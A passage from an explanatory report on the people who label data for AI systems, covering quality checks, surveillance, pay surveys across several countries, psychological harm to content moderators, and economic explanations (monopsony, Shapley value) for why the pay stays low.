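The requester can also reject the answer, which cancels the payment. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* requires "good cause" for a rejection. A worker who disagrees can write to the requester, but Amazon takes no responsibility for settling disputes. The agreement also gives the requester ownership of the work as soon as the worker performs it, with no exception for rejected work, so a requester could keep an answer without paying. The good-cause rule is supposed to prevent this, but a worker owed a few cents is unlikely to pursue the matter.

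#### Hidden tests and agreement scores

Clients buy labels because they do not already know the right ones, so it is hard to tell good work from bad. Intermediaries commonly check the work by mixing in a few questions whose answers they already know. Workers cannot tell which questions these are, and getting too many wrong can end their access to the project.

Small tests of this kind also fail some good workers. If a batch contains ten hidden questions and the pass mark is eight, someone who gets 90 per cent of answers right will still fail about one batch in 14 through bad luck. If the answer key has mistakes, careful workers may do worse than careless ones.

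Intermediaries can also give the same item to several people and compare their answers. Simple agreement can mislead, since two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two workers look for pedestrians in 100 photographs. Each says "yes" to 80 of them, and they agree on 90. By chance alone, they would agree on 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

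Agreement among labellers is only a proxy for accuracy, though. If four people miss a child behind a parked car and a fifth marks the child, the fifth gets the worst score. Experts face a similar problem when their knowledge leads them to an unusual answer. *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (Sarkar, 2023) cites interviews in which AI developers called the health workers, farmers and other specialists who labelled their data "lazy" and "non-compliant". The developers responded with surveillance, incentives and penalties, which left the specialists less room for subtle judgements.

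The scores affect future work as well as current pay. Labour Review's *The Human Cost of Training AI* points out that platforms use ratings and profiles to match AI trainers with buyers. A worker with an unfair score may see fewer tasks and never learn why.

#### Monitoring, secrecy and vanishing projects

Katya's application to Mercor began with an interview by an AI called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. She then had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her own computer. Such software typically logs keyboard and mouse activity and may take screenshots, so a person who stops typing to think can look idle. An intermediary that pays by the hour has a reason to check that people are working, and it also needs to know that they aren't copying their answers from a chatbot.

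Nobody told Katya whose AI she was training, and managers spoke only of "the client". She still enjoyed the work and found the pay good. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced it was over. Mercor soon offered her another project, rating chatbot conversations with people who seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The introductory meeting was at half past six on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She took the project and worked until she had to sleep.

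Similar things have happened on other projects. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project called Musen, which involved thousands of people, and then offered contractors similar work at about a quarter less per hour (Ngo, 2025, *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). On another project that Dzieza describes, workers heard at seven in the evening that tasks were coming. One asked how long the tasks would last, to know "whether I can sleep or not". Nobody answered, so the workers exchanged tips on staying awake.

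Secrecy is common in outsourcing firms too. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 81 people, nearly all of them content moderators and most of them in Kenya. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements, 47 sudden termination and 52 fear of reprisals for speaking up. A union distributed the survey and 83 per cent of respondents were out of work, so the results may well exaggerate how common these problems are. Clients have good reasons to protect users' data and unreleased products, but confidentiality agreements can also stop workers from discussing pay and rules with each other, or from telling their families what they do.

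### Which data workers are reverse centaurs?

Nearly all data workers fill a gap in a machine, so they meet Doctorow's looser definition. His stricter one requires the worker to take orders from software. The table shows how the four problems from warehouses, vans, courts and clinics apply to each kind of data work. The entries are judgements about typical jobs, and conditions vary a lot between employers.

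| Work | Pace | Surveillance | Blame | Skill | Reverse centaur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed image labelling | Timer or quota | Hidden tests, approval rates | Worker loses pay if the client rejects a label | Narrow and repetitive | Yes |
| Rating chatbot answers | Varies by project | Reviewers, sometimes monitoring software | Worker's score falls after a disputed rating | Judgement within a client's guide | Partly |
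| Rubrics and practice environments | Often slower, but with sudden starts and stops | Reviewers, often monitoring software | Reviewers can reject the work | Draws on expertise | Seldom, if the specialist controls the work |
| Moderation | Quota, sometimes under a minute per item | Speed and accuracy scores | Moderator answers for a wrong decision | Complex judgements cut to quick choices | Yes |
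| Standing in for software | A customer is waiting | Often a live count and response times | Worker takes the penalty for a slow or unconvincing reply | Imitating a machine or an invented person | Yes |

Unlike the driver of Uber's test car, data workers seldom receive public blame for an AI system's mistakes, because the public seldom knows they exist. They are penalised privately, through rejected tasks and lower scores, sometimes for the client's own mistakes. For example, a client can give unclear instructions for a labelling task and then reject the workers' answers.

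Unlike the Polish doctors, who may have lost a skill they used to practise, many data workers never get to use their skills, because they are graduates hired to do little more than click. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* calls this "deskilling" and describes workers who feel pressure to label an item even when the right label is unclear. Letting them answer "I don't know" without penalty would use more of their knowledge and would probably produce better data.

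The label "reverse centaur" fits timed microtasks and fast moderation best. On a microtask platform, software can hand out the work, time it, score it and decide who sees the next batch. The label is still imperfect there, because Mechanical Turk workers choose their tasks and can return one without harming their rating. Asia did not have that freedom as a chat operator. The freedom matters less to someone who needs the money and has few other tasks to choose from.

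In outsourcing firms, people often give the orders. Pidoux and colleagues contrast a moderator, who worked nine-hour days with five-minute breaks, with a manager, who had an hour of breaks but had to make the team complete 50 tasks a day. The manager pressured subordinates directly. Outsourcing firms also use software to measure speed and accuracy, so managers and software can both direct the same workers.

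The label "reverse centaur" fits poorly when a specialist chooses the hours and designs the test. A doctor who invents a difficult case and decides what counts as a good diagnosis is more like an examiner. The doctor is still supplying what the model lacks, but the machine does not set the pace or the method. Not everyone with an expert's title has this much control. Katya wrote her own criteria and liked doing so, but she could not plan a week ahead. Her main problem was insecure work, which a freelance writer could have had without any AI.

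Many people who rate answers or write rubrics ultimately work to the client's specification. People at an AI developer decide what an excellent answer looks like, and an intermediary turns that into a guide, a quota and a set of tests. Software then enforces some of it. If a worker thinks a rule is wrong, the person who could change it works for the client, and the worker may not know who the client is.

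## What are AI data workers in poorer countries paid, and what does the work cost them?

The UN's International Labour Organization surveyed data workers in India and Kenya in 2022 and 2023. According to *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, Indians on microtask platforms earned an average of $3.90 an hour, while those in outsourcing firms earned $2.20. Kenyans earned $1.10 in both kinds of work. The Indian figures are surprising because platform workers compete for tasks with people worldwide, which should push their pay below that of workers in outsourcing firms.

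A few high earners explain much of the gap. *Development of AI*, an ILO policy brief by Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024), gives a slightly lower average for the Indian platforms, $3.70 an hour, but a median of only $1.70. The median in Indian outsourcing firms was $2.00, so a typical worker there earned slightly more than one on a platform. The same was true in Kenya, where the medians were $1.10 in outsourcing firms and $0.80 on platforms.

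### From the advertised rate to the real one

Microtask platforms advertise a price per task, so an hourly rate based only on how long a task takes leaves out the time between tasks. In 2017 the ILO surveyed 3,500 platform workers in 75 countries. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020) reports that for every paid hour, they did about 20 minutes of unpaid work such as looking for tasks, taking qualification tests and vetting clients. They averaged $4.43 an hour when only paid time is counted. Including the unpaid time lowers that to $3.32 ($4.43 × 60/80), almost exactly the ILO's own figure of $3.31, which appears in Gizmodo's *UN Study Finds Average American Crowdworker Earns Less*.

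Clients who reject finished work reduce the rate further:

real rate = advertised rate × share of tasks accepted × (paid time / total time).

Suppose a client offers 10 cents for a task that takes three minutes, which works out to $2.00 an hour. If the worker also spends 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, the rate falls to $1.50. If clients reject one task in ten, it falls to $1.35. A 5 per cent withdrawal fee would leave $1.28, more than a third below the advertised rate.

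How much unpaid time lowers hourly earnings varies from place to place. *What if decent work was universal?*, by Rani, Muhindi and colleagues, describes the ILO's survey of 260 Kenyan workers. Platform workers in the survey averaged $1.30 per paid hour, or $1.10 an hour once unpaid time was included. That implies only about ten unpaid minutes for each paid hour. But about 80 per cent of the workers said there were too few tasks, and nearly all wanted more.

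Workers can also be paid late or not in full. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) quotes one worker as saying that Clickworker held payments for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and that workers then had to wait until the start of the next month. Evidence from the Philippines is thinner and comes mostly from journalists. In 2023 the Washington Post interviewed 36 freelancers who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI. All but two said that the company had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for tasks they had completed. The group is too small to give a national rate, but their accounts suggest that the problem was not confined to a few people.

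Office employees do unpaid work too. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, interviewed 32 current and recent workers at Sama in Kenya and Uganda. Some said that correcting tasks, attending meetings and going to compulsory wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours. After Fairwork raised this, Sama changed its overtime policy to count these activities as working time. A worker in Nigeria for the outsourcing firm Hugo told Context (*Data annotation being outsourced as AI use explodes*) that heavy workloads sometimes ran past contracted hours, and that the company paid for overtime only when it had explicitly requested the extra work.

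### How the pay compares with local wages

How the pay compares with local wages depends on whether it is measured by the hour or by the month. Raymond and colleagues surveyed Egyptians on Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024 and received 639 complete responses. Respondents earned an average of $59 a month, less than half the legal minimum wage of about $147. But they spent only 12 hours a week on the platforms. By the hour they earned $1.22, more than the Egyptian average of $1.01.

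At that rate, 40 paid hours a week would bring in about $210 a month, more than the average Egyptian salary of $195. But that many hours are hard to find. Workers complained of an unreliable flow of tasks, and nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month. Three-quarters nevertheless depended on the platforms to pay their bills.

The report also treats $4.43 an hour as the 2017 figure for developing countries, but this was the world average. The African average was $1.33. Comparing this with the Egyptian figure is rough, since one covers a continent and the other a country, but the comparison doesn't suggest that African platform pay has risen.

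Many data workers in Kenya earn at least the minimum wage but less than they need. *Life After Meta* (June 2026), by the pay-research organisation WageIndicator, reports a survey of 57 workers carried out with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group. After pay was adjusted for hours, 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men and none of the women earned the "Living Tariff", which covers living expenses plus the costs that self-employed people have to meet themselves, such as electricity, internet access and insurance.

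In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, about $238. Fairwork says this is above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of a living wage. Sama says it uses a standard method to calculate a living wage, but its version leaves out the cost of feeding dependants. One worker, whom Fairwork calls Michael, still had to borrow money to get by after a recent pay rise.

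A larger survey of 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025, reported in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), found that the most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, against a national average of $540. About half of respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. At $250 a month for 50 hours a week, a worker would earn about $1.15 an hour, very close to the ILO's figure from three years earlier. The national average is a demanding comparison, because most Kenyans work informally, often for much less. The former moderators surveyed by Pidoux and colleagues had earned more. Of the 58 who reported their pay, 34 had earned between $251 and $500 a month, and nine had earned more than $500.

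In Latin America, the value of data work depends heavily on the state of the local economy. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) compares workers in three countries, mostly through a questionnaire posted on Microworkers.

| Country and survey | Sample | Average monthly earnings from data work | Local comparison (monthly) | Share for whom it is the main income |
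|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Tubaro and colleagues | 220, 2021–22 | $83 | Minimum wage $174, average formal wage $614 | 31% |
| Brazil, Tubaro and colleagues | 477, 2023 | $112 | Average income $524 | 34% |
| Venezuela, Tubaro and colleagues | 214, 2021–22 | $70 | Average wage $138 | 75% |

Venezuelans earned the least in dollars but relied on the money most. Even the average Venezuelan wage did not cover a family's basic food, and inflation was eroding wages paid in the local currency, so people worked hard for small sums in dollars. Some workers solved "not a robot" puzzles at $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. Most Argentines in the survey had other sources of income and used data work to save in dollars. The Brazilians were more often women, unemployed or part-time workers. They did about 15.5 hours of data work a week, and their earnings work out at roughly $1.70 an hour.

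Women earn more than men in some groups of workers and less in others. Women on the Indian platforms earned about twice as much as men on average, and Brazilian women earned slightly more than Brazilian men, partly because they logged on more often. Egyptian women earned slightly less than men, as did women in WageIndicator's survey. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) argues that women in Latin America have less access to skilled tasks and have to fit annotation around unpaid care. This is plausible, but its survey had only 30 respondents, and Mushro has ties to Sapien AI, a company in the same industry.

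### Who answers the surveys

None of these surveys can give a country's average pay for data workers, because nobody has a list of data workers to draw a representative sample from. Tubaro and colleagues therefore say statistical representativeness "hardly" applies to their data. They and the Egyptian researchers offered their questionnaires as paid tasks, so they reached people who were still looking for such tasks and missed those who had given up.

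Several of the Kenyan surveys reached workers through unions and associations, which probably attract people with grievances. WageIndicator's fieldwork took place during mass redundancies, after Meta had ended its contract with Sama. Sama refused Fairwork's requests for access to its offices and for a survey of its whole workforce. Fairwork then recruited participants through its own contacts, unions and a public call.

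These biases can skew results in different directions, since a survey on a platform may miss the least successful workers and one that a union distributes may miss the most contented. The Kenyan surveys used different methods but mostly suggest pay of about a dollar an hour, or a few hundred dollars a month, which makes those figures more credible. The surveys are much less reliable on questions such as what share of workers suffer from stress, because unhappy workers have more reason to answer.

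### Contracts, insurance and wasted skills

Employees of outsourcing firms usually have a formal contract, but in Kenya it often lasts only as long as a client's project. Of the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues how long their contracts were, 15 had contracts of less than three months and seven had none. More than a third of those who answered a question about renewals had had their contracts renewed at least three times. Some moderators never received copies of the contracts and confidentiality agreements that bound them. Pidoux, Kgomo and colleagues (2026) used European data protection law to obtain such documents for moderators in Kenya and Nigeria.

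Sama workers say they are "benched" between contracts, waiting without pay or benefits for a renewal that may not come. As of October 2025, the company had no permanent contracts, even for people who had worked there for several years. Workers told Fairwork that fear of being benched led them to work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. A Kenyan moderator, whom AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* calls Lawrence, said that bonuses, schedules and contract renewals depended on scores from the software, so even a small drop could threaten his job.

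Sama has improved in other ways. Contracts now last at least as long as the project, and workers on fixed-term contracts get sick leave, parental leave and private health insurance. Casual workers get none of these benefits. But Fairwork's score for Sama fell from five out of ten in 2023 to three in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect stricter scoring, because Fairwork gave credit for promises in 2023 but only for changes it could confirm in 2025.

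Many other data workers have less protection. In the ILO surveys, more than half of the employees of Indian outsourcing firms had no social security, and few in Kenya had insurance for retirement or injuries at work. Platform workers usually have to arrange their own cover. A 2025 ILO study of online platform work in Latin America found that about 40 per cent of workers had no health or social security coverage, according to Searchlight's *ILO unveils new data on web-based platform work in Latin America* (2025). That study included all kinds of online work, so the figure for data workers could be higher or lower.

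Tubaro (2025) argues in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* that the AI industry relies on other employers in Argentina, where many data workers get their social protection from a main job, and on parents in Madagascar. Data workers in Madagascar mostly work in offices for small local companies, but many of the younger ones live at home because their pay does not cover the cost of living in the capital. If this is right, a wage can be too low to live on and still attract workers, as long as a family or another employer makes up the difference.

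Hours are often long or awkward. In Pidoux and colleagues' survey, 27 of 61 people had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 said they worked more than eight. Outsourcing firms in India and Kenya use rotating shifts, often with regular night work, and some pay a bonus for nights. Platform workers may have to work unsocial hours without a bonus, because tasks tend to appear during the client's business day. More than a quarter of the Brazilians started work in the early morning.

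The work also takes up years of skilled people's time. About 70 per cent of the Egyptian respondents and 63 per cent of the Venezuelans had a university degree. One Indian worker who labelled CT scans told the ILO's researchers that she relied mainly on the biology she had learned in her tenth year of school. Another joined an outsourcing firm hoping to become a data scientist, but realised after three months that outlining objects for car companies would not teach her the skills she needed. An Egyptian engineer wondered whether to leave the degree off an online profile, because some workers believe hiding their qualifications gets them more tasks.

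How much this matters depends on what they would otherwise be doing. If an engineer would have found engineering work, both the engineer and the country lose. If the engineer would have been unemployed, data work didn't cause the loss, though long hours of labelling may still make it harder to look for a better job.

### Psychological harm

The strongest medical evidence concerns people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi between 2019 and 2023. Of the 185 moderators who were suing Meta and Sama, 144 volunteered for an assessment. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. The disorder can make people relive what they saw in flashbacks or nightmares long afterwards. The moderators' lawyers filed Kanyanya's reports with the court.

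A psychiatrist's diagnosis is better evidence than a questionnaire. Even if everyone Kanyanya did not examine was healthy, about three-quarters of the 185 would have the disorder. But people who sue over psychological harm are likely to be worse affected than colleagues who do not, and they have a financial interest in the result. There was also no comparison group of Kenyans in other jobs. The diagnoses are good evidence that many moderators became seriously ill, but they don't establish the rate among all moderators and provide very little evidence about people who label street scenes or shopping receipts.

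Workers for different employers and in different countries have reported psychological harm. Equidem, a human rights organisation, surveyed 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya in 2025 and recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. In Pidoux and colleagues' survey, 54 of 63 people mentioned high emotional stress, and 47 mentioned a lack of psychological support. These are workers' own reports, so they cannot replace a clinical study.

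The December 2025 survey in Kenya found no sign that companies pay more for disturbing work, though employers often pay more for dangerous jobs. Of its 134 respondents, 89 saw graphic content at least some of the time and 60 saw it every day. Those who did earned no more than workers with similar hours and experience who did not. In the ILO's survey, moderation was the worst-paid kind of task on Kenyan platforms, at $0.70 an hour.

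Treatment can also be hard to get. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* says that confidentiality agreements can leave moderators dependent on company-approved doctors. Some counsellors have reportedly broken workers' confidence, which would discourage workers from speaking openly.

Ordinary labelling has less dramatic effects. A Sama annotator whom Fairwork calls Faith said that by the end of a shift her brain felt as if it had been "locked in a tiny container". In WageIndicator's survey, six in ten workers found their work mentally exhausting and nine in ten worried about the future. The redundancies at the time probably raised both figures.

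### The case that these jobs help

Kenya's government sees data work as part of an answer to unemployment. Its AI strategy for 2025–2030 says that AI can create jobs for young people, and President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in digital services, including outsourcing. Fairwork cites a World Bank unemployment rate of 11.9 per cent for Kenyans aged 15 to 24, while the December 2025 survey cites 67 per cent for those aged 15 to 34. Much of the difference probably depends on whether someone who gets by on occasional informal work counts as unemployed. A regular salary of $238 a month could be a real improvement for such a person.

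Companies have made a similar argument for years. The word "microwork" was modelled on "microfinance", small loans to poor people, because its supporters hoped that small digital tasks would also help people out of poverty. Sama presents itself as an ethical employer. Fairwork confirms that Sama pays reliably and on time, which many freelancers can't count on.

Workers often want these jobs. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that technology companies "are providing us with work", and asked them to find out what the pay and conditions were like. Pidoux and colleagues say the moderators they worked with object to their conditions, not to the work. In the ILO's Latin American study, many people valued the flexibility of online work and the chance to add to their income.

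The best evidence that data work benefits workers comes from an experiment with Sama in Nairobi. MIT economists randomly assigned applicants to receive training alone or training plus access to Sama's jobs. Those with access to the jobs had lower unemployment and higher average earnings, according to *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025). Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, so the difference is probably due to the jobs. Wage surveys cannot show this effect because they do not measure what the same people would have earned without data work.

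That result is strong evidence against the claim that data work simply makes poor people poorer. It does not show that the pay is fair, because a job can be better than the alternatives and still pay much less than the employer could afford. It also does not settle whether moderation is worth the health risk, since someone can earn more and also become ill. The shortage of good jobs that makes data work attractive also makes it harder for workers to complain. Faith told Fairwork that when workers raised problems, managers reminded them how many other people would take the job.

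The benefits may not last, either. When Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026, more than 1,000 Kenyan workers lost their jobs. Mwaura was not among them, but he did not know whether he would still have work in a month or two. He said employers outside the industry did not value his eight years of experience.

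## Why is the pay low if AI cannot be built without the work?

AI developers could not have built today's chatbots and self-driving cars without people to label images, rank answers and filter out violent material. Yet many of those people earn only a dollar or two an hour. Pay can stay this low because a buyer can base it on how much it would lose without one particular worker, rather than on what all the work is worth. That loss may be almost nothing if someone else is ready to take over.

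### All the work and one more worker

Suppose a firm can make a product worth $1,000, but only with 50 workers. Suppose also that a hundred people can do the work equally well and that none of them has anything better to do. Without workers there is no product, so the work as a whole is worth $1,000. But if one of the hundred moves away, the firm can hire 50 of the remaining 99 and still make the product. A worker's marginal product, the amount by which output would fall without that worker, is therefore zero for each of the hundred.

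Competition pushes pay towards that figure. If the firm offers $5 each to 50 people, the other 50 get nothing, so they would gain by offering to work for $4. The people they displace would then offer to work for $3, and so on. In practice the bidding stops at whatever people could earn elsewhere. If that is $2, the firm pays about $100 in total, although it would have lost $1,000 without the work.

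This result depends on there being spare workers. If only 50 people could do the job, losing any one of them would cost the firm the whole $1,000, so each would have a marginal product of $1,000. The firm could not pay each of them $1,000, because that would total $50,000. Pay would then depend on how well each side bargained.

Real data work is less extreme than either case. An extra thousand labels will usually improve a model a little, so one more labeller adds something. But the gain tends to shrink as data accumulates, and it can be tiny even when the whole dataset is indispensable.

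### What would be a fair share?

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way to divide what a group produces. In this example, the firm and the 100 workers enter an imaginary room one at a time in random order. The product becomes possible once the room contains the firm and at least 50 workers, and whoever's arrival makes it possible gets credit for the full $1,000. Each party's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

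The firm gets the credit if at least 50 workers arrive before it. The number of workers ahead of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and 51 of those 101 numbers are 50 or more. The firm's Shapley value is therefore $1,000 × 51/101, or about $505. The workers split the remaining $495 equally, so each gets about $4.95.

The Shapley value is a standard of fairness. It shares out everything the group produces, gives equal shares to people who contribute equally, and gives nothing to anyone who never adds anything. Shapley proved that no other rule meets these conditions along with one more, about how to add up separate projects. In the example, the Shapley value reflects the workers' importance as a group, even though the firm could replace any one of them. Someone could still reject it because it leaves out need, effort and financial risk.

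The Shapley value is a poor forecast of pay, though, because nothing obliges the firm to follow it. The firm would have to give each of the 100 people $4.95, including the 50 it never hires, when it could get the work done for $2 per worker. If the hundred could bargain as a group and all refuse to work, the firm could no longer make them compete for the jobs, and their pay could change greatly. The combined amount they deserve by this standard would rise only from $495 to $500.

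### How monopsony power lowers pay further

Workers may be paid less than the value they add. Economists call the extra income a buyer of labour gets from one more worker the marginal revenue product. In a perfectly competitive labour market, a buyer that paid much less than this would lose its workers to rivals. But NBER's *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* explains that some people stay because changing jobs takes time and effort. A buyer has monopsony power when it can pay workers less than they produce because few leave when pay falls. "Monopsony" originally meant a market with a single buyer, but buyers can have this power even when there are many of them.

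Its strength depends on the elasticity of labour supply, e, which measures how strongly workers respond to a buyer's pay. If a 1 per cent rise in pay attracts 4 per cent more workers, e is 4. For a buyer that pays everyone the same rate and chooses the most profitable one,

wage / marginal revenue product = e / (1 + e).

Suppose a buyer has 100 workers at $1 each, and e is 0.1. To attract one more worker, it has to raise everyone's pay by 10 per cent. Its wage bill goes from $100 to about $111, so the extra worker costs about $11. The buyer will hire that worker only if they bring in at least as much. It ends up paying $1 to workers who each bring in about $11, or about 9 per cent of what they produce.

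| Elasticity (e) | Workers lost if pay falls by 10% | Pay as a share of what the worker produces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 67% |
| 4 | 34% | 80% |

A buyer with monopsony power can pay workers less than their work is worth to the buyer, whether that is a lot or a little. A surplus of workers is a different problem because it can make one more worker worth very little to the buyer.

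### Measuring the power of buyers on Mechanical Turk

*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) found that buyers on Mechanical Turk have substantial power over pay, even though there are many of them and a worker can switch with a few clicks. It estimated e, the elasticity of labor supply to an individual buyer, at around 0.1, which means that a buyer who cuts pay slightly loses few workers.

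Dube and colleagues studied records of about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. If workers care a lot about pay, better-paid tasks should disappear from the site sooner. A simple comparison is misleading, because tasks that pay more may also be harder. The researchers therefore trained software to predict each batch's pay and how long it would stay on the site, using details such as its description, size and time limit. Batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted, but 10 per cent more pay shortened the wait by only about 0.8 per cent.

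No list of details can capture everything that makes a task attractive, so the economists also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random. In one, 1,800 people who had said they wanted more work saw the same task, which was to decide whether an Amazon review was positive or negative. Raising the pay from 3 cents to 5 cents, with 600 people offered each amount, increased the acceptance rate only from 59.5 to 61.8 per cent. In another, 68 of 131 people agreed to think up uses for a brick for no pay.

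The average elasticity across the five experiments, weighted by precision, was 0.14. Some of the individual estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero, but they are more convincing together because the results from the experiments and the site's records are so similar.

People may not think about a difference as small as two cents. In *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (2022), Dube, Manning and Naidu tested offers close to $1 and analysed the results alongside an earlier experiment with offers of around 10 cents. Among people who spent more than ten hours on the site and worked mainly for money, the elasticities were still only 0.14 to 0.21. For low-wage workers in Oregon, the researchers estimated elasticities of 1.7 to 2.6, which implies that a buyer using its full power would pay 63 to 72 per cent of what a worker produces.

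In Good Authority's *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren’t* (2018), Suresh Naidu, an economist who worked on both studies, gave three reasons for the buyers' power. About a tenth of the buyers posted 98 to 99 per cent of the tasks. Workers also strongly prefer some tasks to others, so they may not switch for slightly better pay. And good tasks were hard to find because the site didn't let workers sort by real hourly pay or see which buyers had bad reputations.

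Amazon may have had little reason to fix this. VoxEU's *Monopsony in online labour markets* suggests that if buyers are quicker than workers to leave a platform, Amazon can profit from a design that favours buyers.

### Did buyers use the power they had?

Dube and colleagues calculated that Mechanical Turk workers would receive less than 20 per cent of the value they produced if buyers fully used their power to set pay. News reports can easily omit that condition. The researchers measured how workers responded to pay, but did not measure what the finished tasks were worth to buyers.

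Naidu told Good Authority that there was evidence of buyers using their power. Some of it is in *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018), which compared six types of task, such as surveys and finding information, and found that pay was generally higher where workers responded more strongly to it. One would expect this if buyers took advantage of workers who were unlikely to leave. But six types is a very small sample, and the comparison used the time buyers allowed for a task, which may be much longer than the time workers took.

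Other evidence suggests that buyers did not calculate pay very carefully. The most common reward was 30 cents, followed by 5, 50, 10 and 40 cents. Buyers looking for the most profitable rate would not choose round numbers so often. Dube, Manning and Naidu argue that a buyer with monopsony power can set the rate slightly wrong and lose few workers and little profit. Round-number pay is therefore consistent with buyers having a lot of power, but it doesn't suggest that they maximized profit.

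With an elasticity of 0.1, a buyer could have halved its pay and lost only about 7 per cent of willing workers. A buyer who could wait would have lost even less, since an unfilled task stays on the site and someone else may take it later. Either many buyers paid more than they had to, or the work was worth far more to them than they paid. For the formula to hold exactly, someone earning $3 an hour would have had to produce work worth $33 an hour. A company training a valuable model might gain that much from good labels. Academics also used the site, and it is harder to say what an hour of work is worth to a psychologist running a survey.

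Buyers on Mechanical Turk therefore had a great deal of power and probably used some of it. The 20 per cent figure is the least they could have paid, and the share they actually paid may have been higher. The figure also doesn't automatically apply to a Kenyan outsourcing firm, where a worker would have to give up a monthly salary rather than skip a five-cent task.

### Too many workers and too few tasks

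Stanton and Thomas, in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, cite an estimate that 160 million people have registered on online labour platforms. Only some of them do data work, but many more could do the simpler kinds. Most Kenyan platform workers in the ILO survey said there were too few tasks, so a buyer that loses one of them can usually find another.

Tubaro links this surplus to outsourcing. Labelling, unlike driving a taxi, can be done anywhere with an internet connection, so suppliers in many countries compete for the same contracts. That pushes down pay for office employees as well as freelancers. It also limits what a single country can do about low pay, because the work can move if labour there becomes more expensive.

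The competition is not fully worldwide, because platforms restrict some projects to certain countries. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group whose organiser, using a Kenyan phone number, offered verified accounts on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, supposedly based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. One group is not enough to show how common this trade is, and the offers may have been scams. But offering foreign accounts makes sense only if some people think their location, rather than their ability, is keeping them from better work.

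### When the buyer leaves

In March 2024 Kenyans who worked for Remotasks received an email saying the platform was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8", with no specific reason given (Wanga, 2024, *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*). People who tried to open the site found a message saying they had been blocked. Remotasks had been popular with young unemployed Kenyans and people in low-paid jobs (Musau, 2024, *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*), so many of them probably had little to fall back on.

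The email included a promise to pay for completed work. But workers told the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that publishes their own testimony, that they could not withdraw money they had already earned. They said their payment service, AirTM, had frozen their accounts over claims that they had obtained money from Remotasks improperly, and had sent the money back. Kanyugi told CBS News that Remotasks would close people's accounts the day before payday and accuse them of breaking a rule.

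The company disputes this. According to Rojas in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, it told AFP that it had paid for all completed tasks. It acknowledged reducing its presence in Kenya, but said it had closed accounts because their owners had broken its rules. Both may have happened, but individual rule-breaking does not explain why a platform would leave a whole country.

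CBS News reported that Remotasks shut down in Kenya as workers were starting to complain in public. The timing doesn't prove that the company left because of the complaints, but workers elsewhere who hear about the shutdown have a reason to keep quiet about low pay.

American workers for Appen, an outsourcing firm, won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour on a Google project. A year later, Google said it would end its contract with Appen, which got about 30 per cent of its revenue from Google. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would give the work to other suppliers, according to Silva's investigation for SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. The timing suggests that the pay rise may have contributed to the decision, but Google could have had other reasons to change suppliers.

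Sama's loss of its Meta contract in April 2026 shows how much an employment contract can matter. Meta was Sama's biggest client, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* (2026). TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama gave 1,108 employees formal notice of redundancy, and that the job losses were due to take effect later that month in line with Kenyan labour law. The freelancers on Remotasks had no such notice period. But in both cases a foreign company's decision removed the work, and nothing the workers could offer was likely to bring it back.

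### Subcontractors and secret prices

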